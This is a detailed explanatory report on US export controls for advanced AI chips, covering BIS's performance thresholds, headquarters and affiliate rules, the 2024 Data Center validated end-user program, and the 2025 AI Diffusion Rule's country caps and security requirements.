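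The table applies the thresholds to five Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds and the reported sizes of the chips.

| Product | Main market | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data centers | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| A30 | Data centers | 2,640 | 3.2 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but eligible for a license exception |
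| H20 | Data centers | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither category |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after seeing the new rule, and the chip falls just below the rule's thresholds. It has the H100's fast links and more memory than the H100, but the thresholds measure neither. The rule closed the gap that the A800 had used but opened another for chips that calculate slowly and move data quickly. Such chips are well suited to running AI models for users.

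The rule also treated chips differently depending on whether they were meant for data centers. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside 3A090 if its maker did not design or market it for data centers. Gaming chips above that figure, such as the RTX 4090, qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use the exception for China, a seller notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer. The exception also covers everything in 3A090.b, but not data center chips in 3A090.a.

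This distinction depends on the maker's intentions, but a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, the law firm Akin Gump's summary of BIS's April 2024 amendments, notes that BIS still had not explained what "designed or marketed" for a data center means.

BIS also asked for ideas about chips that could not be used for large training runs. It suggested a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. At that rate, sending the 2 terabytes of changes from a single training step of a trillion-parameter model would take more than half an hour. BIS was prepared to exempt such products from 3A090. If such products had existed, BIS would have had less reason to worry about where the chips went.

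### Licences for the Gulf and other countries

Until November 2023, a seller needed a licence under 3A090 only for China and Macau. The extension to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 added all six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), which are in D:4, as well as Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which are in D:1. Israel is also in D:4 but remained exempt because it is in A:6.

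BIS said it wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. The country groups matched this aim only roughly. D:4 concerns missile technology and was not designed for AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore have large data center industries and trade closely with China, but they were in none of the three groups, so location alone did not trigger a licence requirement there. BIS did not correct this until November 2026, in the rule that, according to Morrison Foerster, also restored the licence requirements for the three groups.

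BIS treated the newly covered countries much more mildly than China. It generally presumed approval of applications for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, but presumed denial if the recipient was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent company. It also issued a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2025, so that companies from outside these countries could keep assembling and testing chips there for use elsewhere. The licence requirement was meant for chips that would run in the newly covered countries.

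### The headquarters test

BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers outside China. An American seller could, for example, ship H100s to a Shenzhen cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, because 3A090 did not require a licence for exports to Germany.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any foreign country if they know that the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their AI models. It placed the requirement in § 744.23, the section it had created a year earlier for supercomputers and chip factories. The same rule extended that section's supercomputer provisions from China and Macau to all D:5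 countries.

BIS's stated reason concerned data centers, but the test depends on ownership, regardless of how many chips are exported or how the company plans to use them. A single H100 for a Chinese company's office in Paris needs a licence, as do 10,000 for its data center in Marseille. Because the test applies only to exports, it does not affect a Chinese-owned data center in Virginia that buys its chips inside the United States.

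The test also depends only on who receives the chips, so it does not stop a German company from renting its Frankfurt servers to a customer in Beijing.

It can be hard for a seller to decide where a customer has its headquarters. A cloud company might have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, its chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing. Akin Gump noted that the April 2024 amendments gave no guidance on how to decide. The amendments also made the decision more important, because they extended the presumption of denial to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company is Chinese.

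### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The headquarters test covers subsidiaries automatically, but only for advanced computing items. The Entity List applies to far more goods, but under BIS's "legally distinct" standard, a listing covers a company's branch offices and not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. This is why BIS wrote ten entries for Cambricon in December 2022, and why an eleventh Cambricon company could have started out unlisted.

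The 50 percent ownership rule of September 2025, which BIS called the Affiliates Rule, would have ended this. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed organizations. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a data center operator and another owns 25 percent, the operator is covered. If their combined share is 49 percent, the operator is not covered, but the seller has to treat the ownership as a warning sign and investigate further.

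The rule would have made compliance much harder. A seller can check a list of names in minutes, but tracing the owners of a private company through several countries can take weeks and may fail. BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete, but still held sellers strictly liable, so an honest mistake about ownership could be a violation. A seller that knew a buyer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of the owner's stake had to resolve the question, use a license exception or apply for a license.

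The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025. BIS estimated that this would spare companies 245 licence applications over the year. In November 2026 a second BIS notice extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Neither notice mentions China, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the US and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China, acting at almost the same time, would keep its restrictions on American organizations suspended for another two months, in line with the latest trade talks.

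Diplomacy now also affects whether new companies are added to the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). This is a practical weakness of controlling AI computing through named companies, because a company that meets the criteria for listing can keep buying for as long as the government prefers not to list it.

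### Why data centers needed a form of approval

The longer list of countries and the headquarters test caused difficulties for data centers that BIS had no particular wish to stop. For example, an American cloud company that wanted to install 25,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi in 2024 would have needed a license for them before the site could open. As data center chips in 3A090.a, the H100s did not qualify for the new license exception, although gaming cards going to the same city did.

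A licence covers a stated quantity of goods for stated parties. The 25,000 chips would fill 3,125 servers with eight chips each, and if the company bought the servers from three exporters, each exporter would need authorization. Adding another 10,000 chips would require more applications, and selling one of the halls could require a licence for the transfer. The presumption of approval made a refusal less likely, but the company still did not know when it would get an answer, and it had to commit money to land, power and cooling long before the servers arrived.

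Much of the work was also repetitive for BIS. To judge whether chips might end up in China, a licensing officer would want to know who owned the site, how the operator guarded it and who its customers were. The answers would be largely the same for every exporter and every batch of servers. BIS and the exporters would both save effort if BIS examined the data center once, approved it, and then checked that it kept to the conditions.

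Even in countries where location did not trigger a licence requirement, sellers had to apply the headquarters test. A seller of servers to a new operator in Singapore, for example, had to work out without guidance from BIS whether the operator had a Chinese parent, and risked a penalty if it ignored warning signs. A government decision that the operator was an acceptable recipient would settle the question for every seller.

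BIS already had a suitable legal model in its validated end-user program. Under it, BIS had approved companies in China, including AMD's Chinese subsidiary and the Shanghai chipmaker Huahong Grace, to receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2023 BIS reworded both companies' entries so that the new classifications for AI hardware would not widen their existing approvals. BIS did not yet offer an equivalent for data centers, so suppliers of a site in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had to apply for ordinary licences.

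## The 2024 program for approving foreign data centers

BIS opened its validated end-user (VEU) program to foreign data centers on 2 October 2024. An operator in the Gulf, for example, could ask the US government for a single review of its building, security and customers. If it passed, any supplier could send it AI chips without applying for a licence. BIS built this "Data Center VEU" on a procedure it had used since 2007, mainly for the chip industry in China.

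### Seventeen years of approving factories

A company joins the older program by asking BIS to approve particular goods for use at particular addresses. If BIS agrees, it adds the company, the goods and the addresses to a public table in the EAR, Supplement No. 7 to part 748.

When BIS published the data center rule in the Federal Register (2024), the table of validated end users had eleven entries, ten for China and one for India. Five belonged to companies with chip factories, including Samsung in Xi'an and SK hynix in Wuxi. Three more belonged to companies that made or serviced chipmaking equipment, and one belonged to AMD, which designed chips. The other two were for a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin and a General Electric engineering center in Bangalore.

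Some approvals were much broader than others. The Boeing plant could receive certain machine tools if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. Samsung could receive almost anything subject to the EAR that it needed to make flash memory, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips. The addresses could be very exact. The entry for the equipment maker Lam Research listed more than a dozen warehouses and identified offices by room number.

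Approval in advance can replace many licences. BIS estimated in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that removing three factories in China from the validated end-user program would add 1,000 licence applications a year.

Companies in China could use the goods only for civil purposes. They also had to avoid the activities described in part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use and end-user controls. BIS exempted Samsung and SK hynix from certain part 744 restrictions on advanced chip factories, which would otherwise have applied to their plants despite their VEU status.

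### Which sites and goods qualified

Suppose that in October 2024 an Omani company wants to install 10,000 H100s in a data center near Muscat. It will own the building and the chips, use some of the computing power itself and rent out the rest.

The site is eligible because sellers need a licence to send AI chips to Oman and the country is not under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) also lists Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as eligible. According to the law firm, the program covered countries in groups D:1 and D:4 except those in D:5.

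On this reading, the program could not help a Singapore operator whose suppliers were unsure whether it had a Chinese parent, because Singapore was in neither group. BIS excluded the D:5 countries but did not name Macau. Read literally, the 2024 rule therefore made a data center in Macau eligible, although the government was very unlikely to approve one. BIS ruled Macau out in guidelines it added in January 2025.

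An approval can cover any item on the control list that needs a licence for Oman and is "necessary for a data center", including servers and their controlled network equipment. It cannot cover military goods in BIS's 600 series or anything controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons. The rule does not define "necessary", but the applicant has to list the controlled items it wants and explain why the data center requires them.

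### The application

The Omani company applies by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS, or a supplier may apply on its behalf. Supplement No. 8 to part 748 lists what the request must contain. The first part, which is the same for factories and data centers, covers the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its relationships with governments and armed forces, and the street address of every site (a post office box is not enough). The company also gives the classification, performance and intended use of each item. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement accepting the program's restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

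The second part, which applies only to data centers, has ten headings. Under one, the company lists its "current and potential customers", unless a law prohibits this or circumstances are similarly exceptional. Under another, it describes its dealings with organizations on the Entity List and on BIS's separate list of military end users. If the Omani company also runs a mobile network on Huawei equipment, it has to disclose its relationship with Huawei. In the preamble to the rule, BIS extends this disclosure to several sanctions lists kept by the Treasury and State departments, but Supplement No. 8 does not mention them.

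The company must also submit a technology control plan describing how much computing power each end use requires. The plan might assign 3,000 chips to an Arabic language model, 2,000 to oil-field simulations and 5,000 to cloud customers. BIS could then compare the plan with the company's later reports. If the simulations turned out to need 200 chips, BIS could ask who was using the other 1,800.

The rule treats the information in a company's application as a set of "continuing representations". The company must promptly report any material change, both while the application is pending and after BIS has approved the site. A Chinese investor buying a fifth of the company would almost certainly count as a material change, but it is less clear whether a new customer renting 300 chips would.

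### The security requirements

The 2024 rule requires applicants to describe their security measures, which the US agencies then assess, but it sets no minimum level of security. BIS can require particular measures in its approval letter. The table shows what the rule itself requires and what it leaves open.

| Subject | Required by the rule | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and logical access | A description of the protection at each site, and the policies on employees' access | How strong the protection must be |
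| Cybersecurity | A plan | Which technical standard the plan must meet |
| Logging and monitoring | A plan | Which events to record, and for how long |
| Tenant identity | For cloud providers, a process for managing tenants' identities and access | What proof of identity to demand, and whom to turn away |
| Personnel | A security plan | Which people to exclude |
| Incidents | A plan for identifying, investigating and reporting them | How quickly to report, and to whom |
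| Chinese equipment | An overview of a supply chain plan that keeps out Chinese-origin equipment and Chinese vendors | How far down the supply chain this goes |
| On-site reviews | Written consent to reviews by US officials | How often they come, and with how much notice |

Physical access means getting into the building and reaching the racks, which guards, cameras and locks can prevent. Logical access means logging in to the machines. It matters at least as much, because a customer on another continent can use 1,000 chips with a password. BIS gives around-the-clock monitoring and third-party monitoring as examples of suitable protection, but requires neither.

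BIS refers in the preamble to "relevant NIST standards" for cybersecurity, meaning those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency whose security guidance many companies follow. It does not name a particular standard, and Supplement No. 8 calls for only a "cybersecurity plan". An applicant that followed another recognized standard might still meet the rule, but it couldn't be sure that the reviewers would agree.

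Several of the other requirements depend on logging. Without records of who used which machines and when, the operator cannot investigate an intrusion or tell BIS how its customers used the chips.

The requirement on tenant identity applies only to cloud providers. If the Omani company rents out chips by the hour through a website, it is clearly a cloud provider and needs a way to establish who its customers are. If it leases an entire hall to one AI developer for three years, it may consider itself a landlord rather than a cloud provider, even though that developer could train a far larger model than any hourly customer. BIS would then have to rely on the customer list and the letter.

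The sample conditions on personnel depend mostly on whom people work for. BIS says that a letter may prohibit access by individuals working for entities or countries of concern, and by any national working for a party on the Entity List. Neither example bars a Chinese engineer employed by the Omani company. The second would bar a visiting technician employed by Sugon, which is on the Entity List, regardless of the technician's nationality.

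The exclusion of Chinese equipment is the most demanding item in the table if BIS meant it literally. In the preamble, BIS describes excluding "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors", which would not cover most ordinary Chinese goods. But Supplement No. 8, which is part of the regulation, refers to all "PRC-origin equipment" entering the data center environment. That could include fans, power supplies and the optical modules that connect servers, many of which come from Chinese factories. The wording does not distinguish between a Chinese fan and a Chinese network switch, though a reviewer concerned about espionage would care very little about the fan and a great deal about the switch.

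### The host government and the vote

The Omani company cannot complete the process without its government. In the preamble, BIS said that an interested company's government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State departments and give assurances that the technology will be used safely and securely. A company with excellent security could therefore fail to get approval because its government was slow or unwilling to negotiate.

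It is less clear whether these assurances are legally required. Section 748.15 of the EAR, which governs the program, does not mention them. It says only that reviewers will consider the country's export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a press release, says the program "may include" assurances from the host government. King & Spalding treats them as compulsory, which was the sensible assumption for an applicant given how the government decides.

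The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes others, decides on applications. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must agree unanimously to approve a company or add items to an existing approval, but can remove an approval by majority vote. The State Department alone could therefore block an application until, for example, Oman's government provided a written promise. For the Entity List, the committee can add a party by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so in both cases the stricter outcome needs fewer votes.

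The committee looks at the company's record on export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent "misuse and diversion of computing resources". It also considers whether officials should visit the site before approving it. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement or disqualify the company from receiving ordinary licences.

### From the letter to the first delivery

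If the committee approves the site, BIS sends the company a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions. BIS says it will tailor these conditions to the national security and foreign policy risks of each case, so two approved data centers in the same city could operate under different rules.

According to the press release, BIS then adds the data center to the EAR by name and location, and deliveries can begin. However, Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) mentions a case in which a company had its letter but BIS had not yet updated the public table.

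If the Omani company buys its 1,250 servers from three suppliers, none of the suppliers needs a licence. Each must obtain a certification about the end use from the company before making its first shipment. Each must also notify the company in writing of the items it is sending under the program and their classifications, but one notice may cover several shipments. If one of the suppliers ships from Taiwan, the delivery is a reexport, and that supplier must report the quantity, value and classification of its goods to BIS every six months.

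The approval is of little use if the company later wants to sell its equipment. The company can move servers between its own approved sites in Oman, but it needs separate authorization to sell 100 of them to a local university. A factory in the older program has more freedom because its authorization also covers transfers within the country.

Data centers also have less freedom over where they use the equipment. A factory may use its goods at its own facility or at one over which it has "effective control". BIS omitted the second option for data centers, which is a problem because companies often put their servers in another company's building. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with guidance that the owner of the chips should apply, and that an applicant unable to vouch for everything itself must identify the other companies involved in running the site.

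### Two links to the end-use controls

A data center may not use items it receives under the program for any activity described in part 744. If the Omani company knowingly rented servers to a laboratory designing nuclear weapons, it would break the terms of its approval. BIS did not allow exemptions like those of Samsung and SK hynix.

The rule refers to part 744 as a whole, so its effect changes whenever BIS amends that part. In October 2024, part 744 contained no general control on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so it did not stop an approved site from renting 2,000 H100s to an unlisted Chinese developer for ordinary commercial work.

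One of BIS's sample conditions for an authorization letter is a commitment not to provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern. By making this limit a condition of receiving the chips, BIS could restrict the remote rental it had left unaddressed in October 2023. But the limit would bind only operators that applied and received a letter containing it.

BIS did not publish a threshold for these letters or explain how it would measure one. If a letter had used 12 million TPP, the figure BIS adopted for a wider control in 2026, the Omani company could have rented about 750 of its 10,000 H100s to the customers in question. Because TPP ignores how long chips run, a customer renting 2,000 chips for a week would exceed such a limit, while one renting 40 chips for a year would stay under it despite getting slightly more computation in total. A letter could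 avoid this by capping chip-hours, but the operator would then need a reliable record of every customer's use.

### Reports and reviews

Twice a year, the company must send BIS a report listing the items it has received, when they arrived and who received them. The report must also describe how the company's computing power is being used and list its current customers with "a description of their utilization". The report for January to June is due on 15 July, and the report for July to December is due on 15 January.

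The inventory is the most precise part. If the suppliers' records show 10,000 chips delivered and the company reports 9,200, BIS knows to ask about the other 800. The descriptions of use are much less precise. BIS did not require operators to state the number of operations in a training run, the size of the resulting model, or even whether a customer was training models. "AI research" might be acceptable unless BIS demanded more in its letter.

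The reports can also arrive long after the activity they cover. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month. A customer's run from mid-January to mid-February would first appear in the July report, five months after it ended.

BIS can ask to review the records of both the suppliers and the data center, including on site. On these visits, officials can check serial numbers, access logs and door locks, but they can learn little about past computations from inspecting the servers themselves.

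### Objections to the program

BIS issued the rule in final form without first asking for comments, so unlike with the October 2022 rule, it never had to answer objections in public. The requirements still make some of the difficulties clear, and BIS's stated reasons for the program partly address them.

The most obvious difficulty is the work of applying. King & Spalding warned of "significant hurdles" at the application stage, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* noted that the barriers to entry were higher than in the older program. BIS used a standard estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, or just under five hours for the ten applications it expected. That estimate is too low, because no company could write the required cybersecurity, personnel and supply chain plans for a large data center in half an hour.

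BIS weighed this burden against the benefit of avoiding separate licences. How much an operator gains depends on how it buys chips. The Omani company might do better with three ordinary licences if it plans to fill only one hall. Applying to the program makes more sense for a company that expects to add chips every few months from several suppliers, or that wants to assure its lenders that the next delivery won't have to wait for a licensing decision.

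The customer list is a more serious difficulty for cloud companies. Their customers may have asked for confidentiality, and a list of potential customers would reveal the company's sales plans. Some customers also sign up online with a credit card, so an operator can't know their names a year ahead. The exception for legal prohibitions helps a company whose national law protects client data, but not one that has only promised its clients confidentiality. Yet BIS could hardly drop the requirement, because the Omani site might be perfectly guarded and still rent most of its chips to a front company for a Chinese military institute. The customer list is the part of the application most likely to reveal this.

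A foreign government might also object to US officials inspecting a privately owned building on its territory, particularly if its own ministries keep data there. The program allows for that government's consent, since no company has to apply and BIS expected the host government to be involved. But the choice is not entirely free, because a company without VEU status still needs US permission for its chips, and BIS can attach conditions to an ordinary licence too.

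The lack of clear standards is the hardest objection to answer. Applicants had to spend money on security before knowing what level the committee would accept, and there were no earlier approvals to learn from. BIS defended setting conditions individually as a way to match them to each case's risks, which is reasonable for a handful of very different sites. It also promised further rules and guidance. The January 2025 guidelines were somewhat more specific. They required applicants to have a credible plan for meeting "established" standards for large data centers, or a record of meeting them. Applicants also had to be free of ties to military end users and have a credible plan for respecting human rights or a record of doing so.

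### Has BIS approved any data centers?

BIS expected the rule to lead to about ten applications, but it is not known to have approved any data centers. On the program's first day, in October 2024, all eleven entries in the table were for the older program. An early approval may have gone unnoticed, since a letter can precede an entry in the table.

The program had little time to attract applicants in its original form. The AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, fifteen weeks after the Data Center VEU took effect. The rule split the program into Universal and National authorizations (UVEU and NVEU), according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. An operator that had started its application in October would have had to reconsider it, possibly before its government had begun talks with the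 State Department.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not remove the text from its regulations. Morrison Foerster says it was then uncertain which elements of the rule were still valid. As late as July 2026, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still included § 748.15 and the January 2025 data center guidelines, but companies could not know whether BIS would follow these detailed application instructions.

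In July 2026 BIS waived the licence requirement for approved companies in the United Arab Emirates, naming them in a new supplement to part 740 instead of adding them to the VEU table (Federal Register, 2026). The UAE had been one of the most likely places for a Data Center VEU because it planned large AI sites and had faced a licence requirement since 2023.

### The factories lose their status

While the data center program was largely unused, BIS removed some companies from the older program in December 2024. The rule that removed them, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also added companies to the Entity List.

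In September 2025 BIS published its decision to remove Intel's former memory-chip business in Dalian, Samsung's factory in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi from the table, effective 31 December. The table still listed the Dalian plant as Intel Semiconductor. The only reason BIS gave was that the committee had decided on the removals, and it did not accuse the companies of breaking any conditions. Suppliers had four months before they would again need licences to send the companies controlled goods.

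Samsung had held VEU status since 2013, but its broad approval for almost everything the factory needed dated only from October 2023. A data center would face the same risk, because the 2024 rule lets the government revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. If it lost its approval, the Omani company could keep running the chips it had already installed, subject to the EAR, but its suppliers would need licences to provide replacements or equip the next hall. The loss could also concern lenders that had relied on the company's VEU status.

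## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its data center authorizations

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and capped the computing power that companies could install in most countries. It would also have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

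BIS had based its earlier chip controls on the view that even a few AI chips could help the Chinese military. The new rule focused on large quantities of chips, whoever bought them. BIS reasoned that only large clusters can train the most advanced models, so it could slow the spread of those models by controlling where companies built the clusters.

### Three groups of countries

The worldwide requirement covered chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and computers containing them. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for these items to every destination, so a shipment of H100s from Taiwan to Chile came under US law. The effect on buyers varied by country.

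BIS named 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A Norwegian company could keep buying chips for a site near Oslo under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The company first had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the partner countries and the United States, or rent them to such companies for training frontier models. The exception depended on location and ownership, so an Emirati-owned data center in Oslo could not use it.

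BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 countries in D:5, including China, Russia and Iran.

The rule capped chip exports to all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. These included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf monarchies and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland.

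Small buyers in the capped countries could avoid licensing through another license exception, Low Processing Performance. It let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it bought directly from the exporter. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A separate exception for manufacturing let factories in these countries keep assembling and testing servers for use elsewhere.

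### The allocation for each country

A company in a capped country that wanted more chips could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until licences for that country totalled 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, after which its policy was to refuse. Perkins Coie converts the allocation to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which is about how many H100s would add up to 790 million TPP.

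Every capped country had the same allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could receive no more chips under ordinary licences than Malta. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave security assurances, but the list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule appeared.

BIS required a purchase order with each application so that companies would not reserve a country's allocation for chips they might never buy. It also limited most of these licences to one year instead of the usual four. Chips that failed or left the country no longer counted against the country's allocation.

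The rule was unclear about whether a capped country's allocation applied to American companies that sought ordinary licences there. One paragraph gave these companies a presumption of approval because of where they were headquartered, but another applied the allocation to any shipment to a capped country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of answers to companies' questions, supports the second reading, since it counts every licensed chip against the host country's allocation unless the buyer has VEU status.

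A country's allocation was large enough to train a frontier model of the time. If a single company obtained all 50,000 chips, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. A country could also have more chips than its allocation, because chips for approved data center companies did not count against it.

### Universal and National VEU

BIS divided the Data Center VEU into two authorizations. If the owner of the chips had another company operate them, that company needed its own authorization.

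| | Universal VEU (UVEU) | National VEU (NVEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States or a partner country | Companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau |
| Where they can build | Any country outside D:5 and Macau, under one authorization | One country for each authorization |
| Ceiling | A share of the company's total computing power | A fixed amount of TPP for each company in each country |
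| Agreement with the host government | Not a condition of approval | Required by the annex, though another section says only that BIS "may" seek assurances |
| Customer list | None | Current and potential customers in the application, current customers in later reports |
| Timing | A decision within 30 days "as appropriate", then 180 days' notice before the first delivery to a new site | No stated deadline |
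| Extra conditions | None beyond the security annex | Possible, depending on the country |

A UVEU could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An American UVEU also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS calculated these shares from the total TPP of all the 3A090.a chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

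The NVEU ceiling began at 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 316.5 million each quarter to 1,899 million in early 2026. It then rose by 791.25 million each quarter to 5,064 million, or about 320,000 H100s, for all of 2027. Each ceiling applied to a company's total in a country, so the figures for different years cannot be added together. BIS set the ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

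Several NVEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling, alongside any number of UVEUs. Malaysia could therefore have hosted 7 percent of the computing power of every large American cloud company, plus up to 320,000 H100s for each approved local company. The rule limited how much computing power each company could place in a country, but not how much the country could host in total.

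### Placing 100,000 chips

Suppose an American cloud company with UVEU status owns 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP. At least 50,000 must be in the United States. Up to 25,000 can be in capped countries, with no more than 7,000 in any one country. Three capped countries could hold only 21,000, so the company needs at least four to use its full 25 percent. It might keep 50,000 chips in the United States, put 7,000 each in the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil and 4,000 in Poland, and divide the remaining 25,000 between Germany and Japan.

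If the company then wants 10,000 chips in the Emirates, it must own at least 142,858 in total, because 10,000 is 7 percent of that number. To add 3,000 chips there, it would have to buy almost 43,000 altogether. At least half of the new total would also have to be in the United States.

A German company with the same 100,000 chips faces the 25 and 7 percent limits but doesn't need to keep any chips in the United States.

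The shares can change even if the company sends no more chips abroad. If the American company scraps 20,000 H100s in Texas, its total falls to 80,000, and its 7,000 chips in the Emirates make up 8.75 percent. Under the rule, a UVEU cannot "transfer or install" more than its share in a country, so the company might not violate the 7 percent limit. But 62.5 percent of its computing power would be abroad, so it would be more likely to violate the 50 percent limit, which BIS measures on fixed reporting dates.

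An Emirati company with NVEU status could put all 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi from around the end of 2025, fourteen times as many as an American UVEU of the same size could place there. BIS did not reserve NVEU status for foreign companies, so an American company that wanted one very large site in the Emirates might have done better to apply for it. But the company would apparently have had to do without UVEU status, since the UVEU shares counted everything it owned.

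### The security annex

BIS replaced the open-ended security plans of 2024 with Supplement No. 10 to part 748, an annex of 19 numbered paragraphs that applied to both kinds of VEU. The table compares its main conditions with those of October 2024.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A plan, with no named standard | NIST 800-53 at the FedRAMP High level, with nine additional controls and a yearly outside assessment |
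| Buildings | A description of the protection | No windows in server core areas, and either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | A personnel plan | Vetting that covers past employers |
| Chinese equipment | A plan to exclude all "PRC-origin equipment" | No dependence on Chinese AI chips, advanced network equipment or products on a US telecommunications blacklist |
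| Chinese investors | Disclosure of ownership | A report on nearly every stake, and a review of foreign influence |
| Frontier training | No general condition | Banned outside the United States and the partner countries without BIS's permission |
| Twice-yearly reports | Chips, customers and how customers use them | Chips at each facility, with a customer list only for NVEUs |

NIST 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures that US agencies use for their own computer systems. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, requires many of these measures at its High level, for systems where a breach could cause severe harm. The nine additional controls include a security operations center and tests in which people try to break into the building. An assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to certify compliance every year, so the Omani company in the earlier example would have needed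 an assessor approved by a US government program.

The annex also applied three sections of a Defense Department manual on building rooms for handling secret intelligence. Companies needed ways to detect tampering with the chips and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing them. For deliveries, they had to record who had custody of the chips at each stage and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

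The staffing conditions were stricter than BIS's 2024 examples, which concerned people's current employers. The company now had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had ever worked for the Chinese government or military, or for an organization on the Entity List, such as Huawei. An engineer who had worked for an unlisted Chinese company would need extra vetting, but Chinese nationality alone did not bar anyone.

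BIS dropped the broad equipment wording of 2024 and focused on AI chips and network hardware. The annex was also more specific about investors. If a Chinese company bought a fifth of the Omani operator, the operator would have to report the purchase and would probably fail the review of foreign influence. The only stakes exempt from reporting were those below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on a US or partner-country stock exchange.

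Reporting on where chips were became more precise. A VEU had to account for its chips at each facility, including those that had been lost, broken or sold. An applicant for NVEU authorization also had to explain how it would verify that its chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested timing the chips' replies to nearby secure servers, since a long delay can indicate that a chip is far away. The revised rule no longer required operators to describe their customers' use of computing power in regular reports, but they had to keep usage logs, which BIS could ask to see.

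Companies had an extra eight months, until 15 January 2026, to meet the paragraphs on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel.

### Conditions on training and hosting models

The training restriction applied to any model whose weights were controlled, usually a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Neither a UVEU nor an NVEU could train such a model, even in part, in a capped country without BIS's permission. They also could not rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries.

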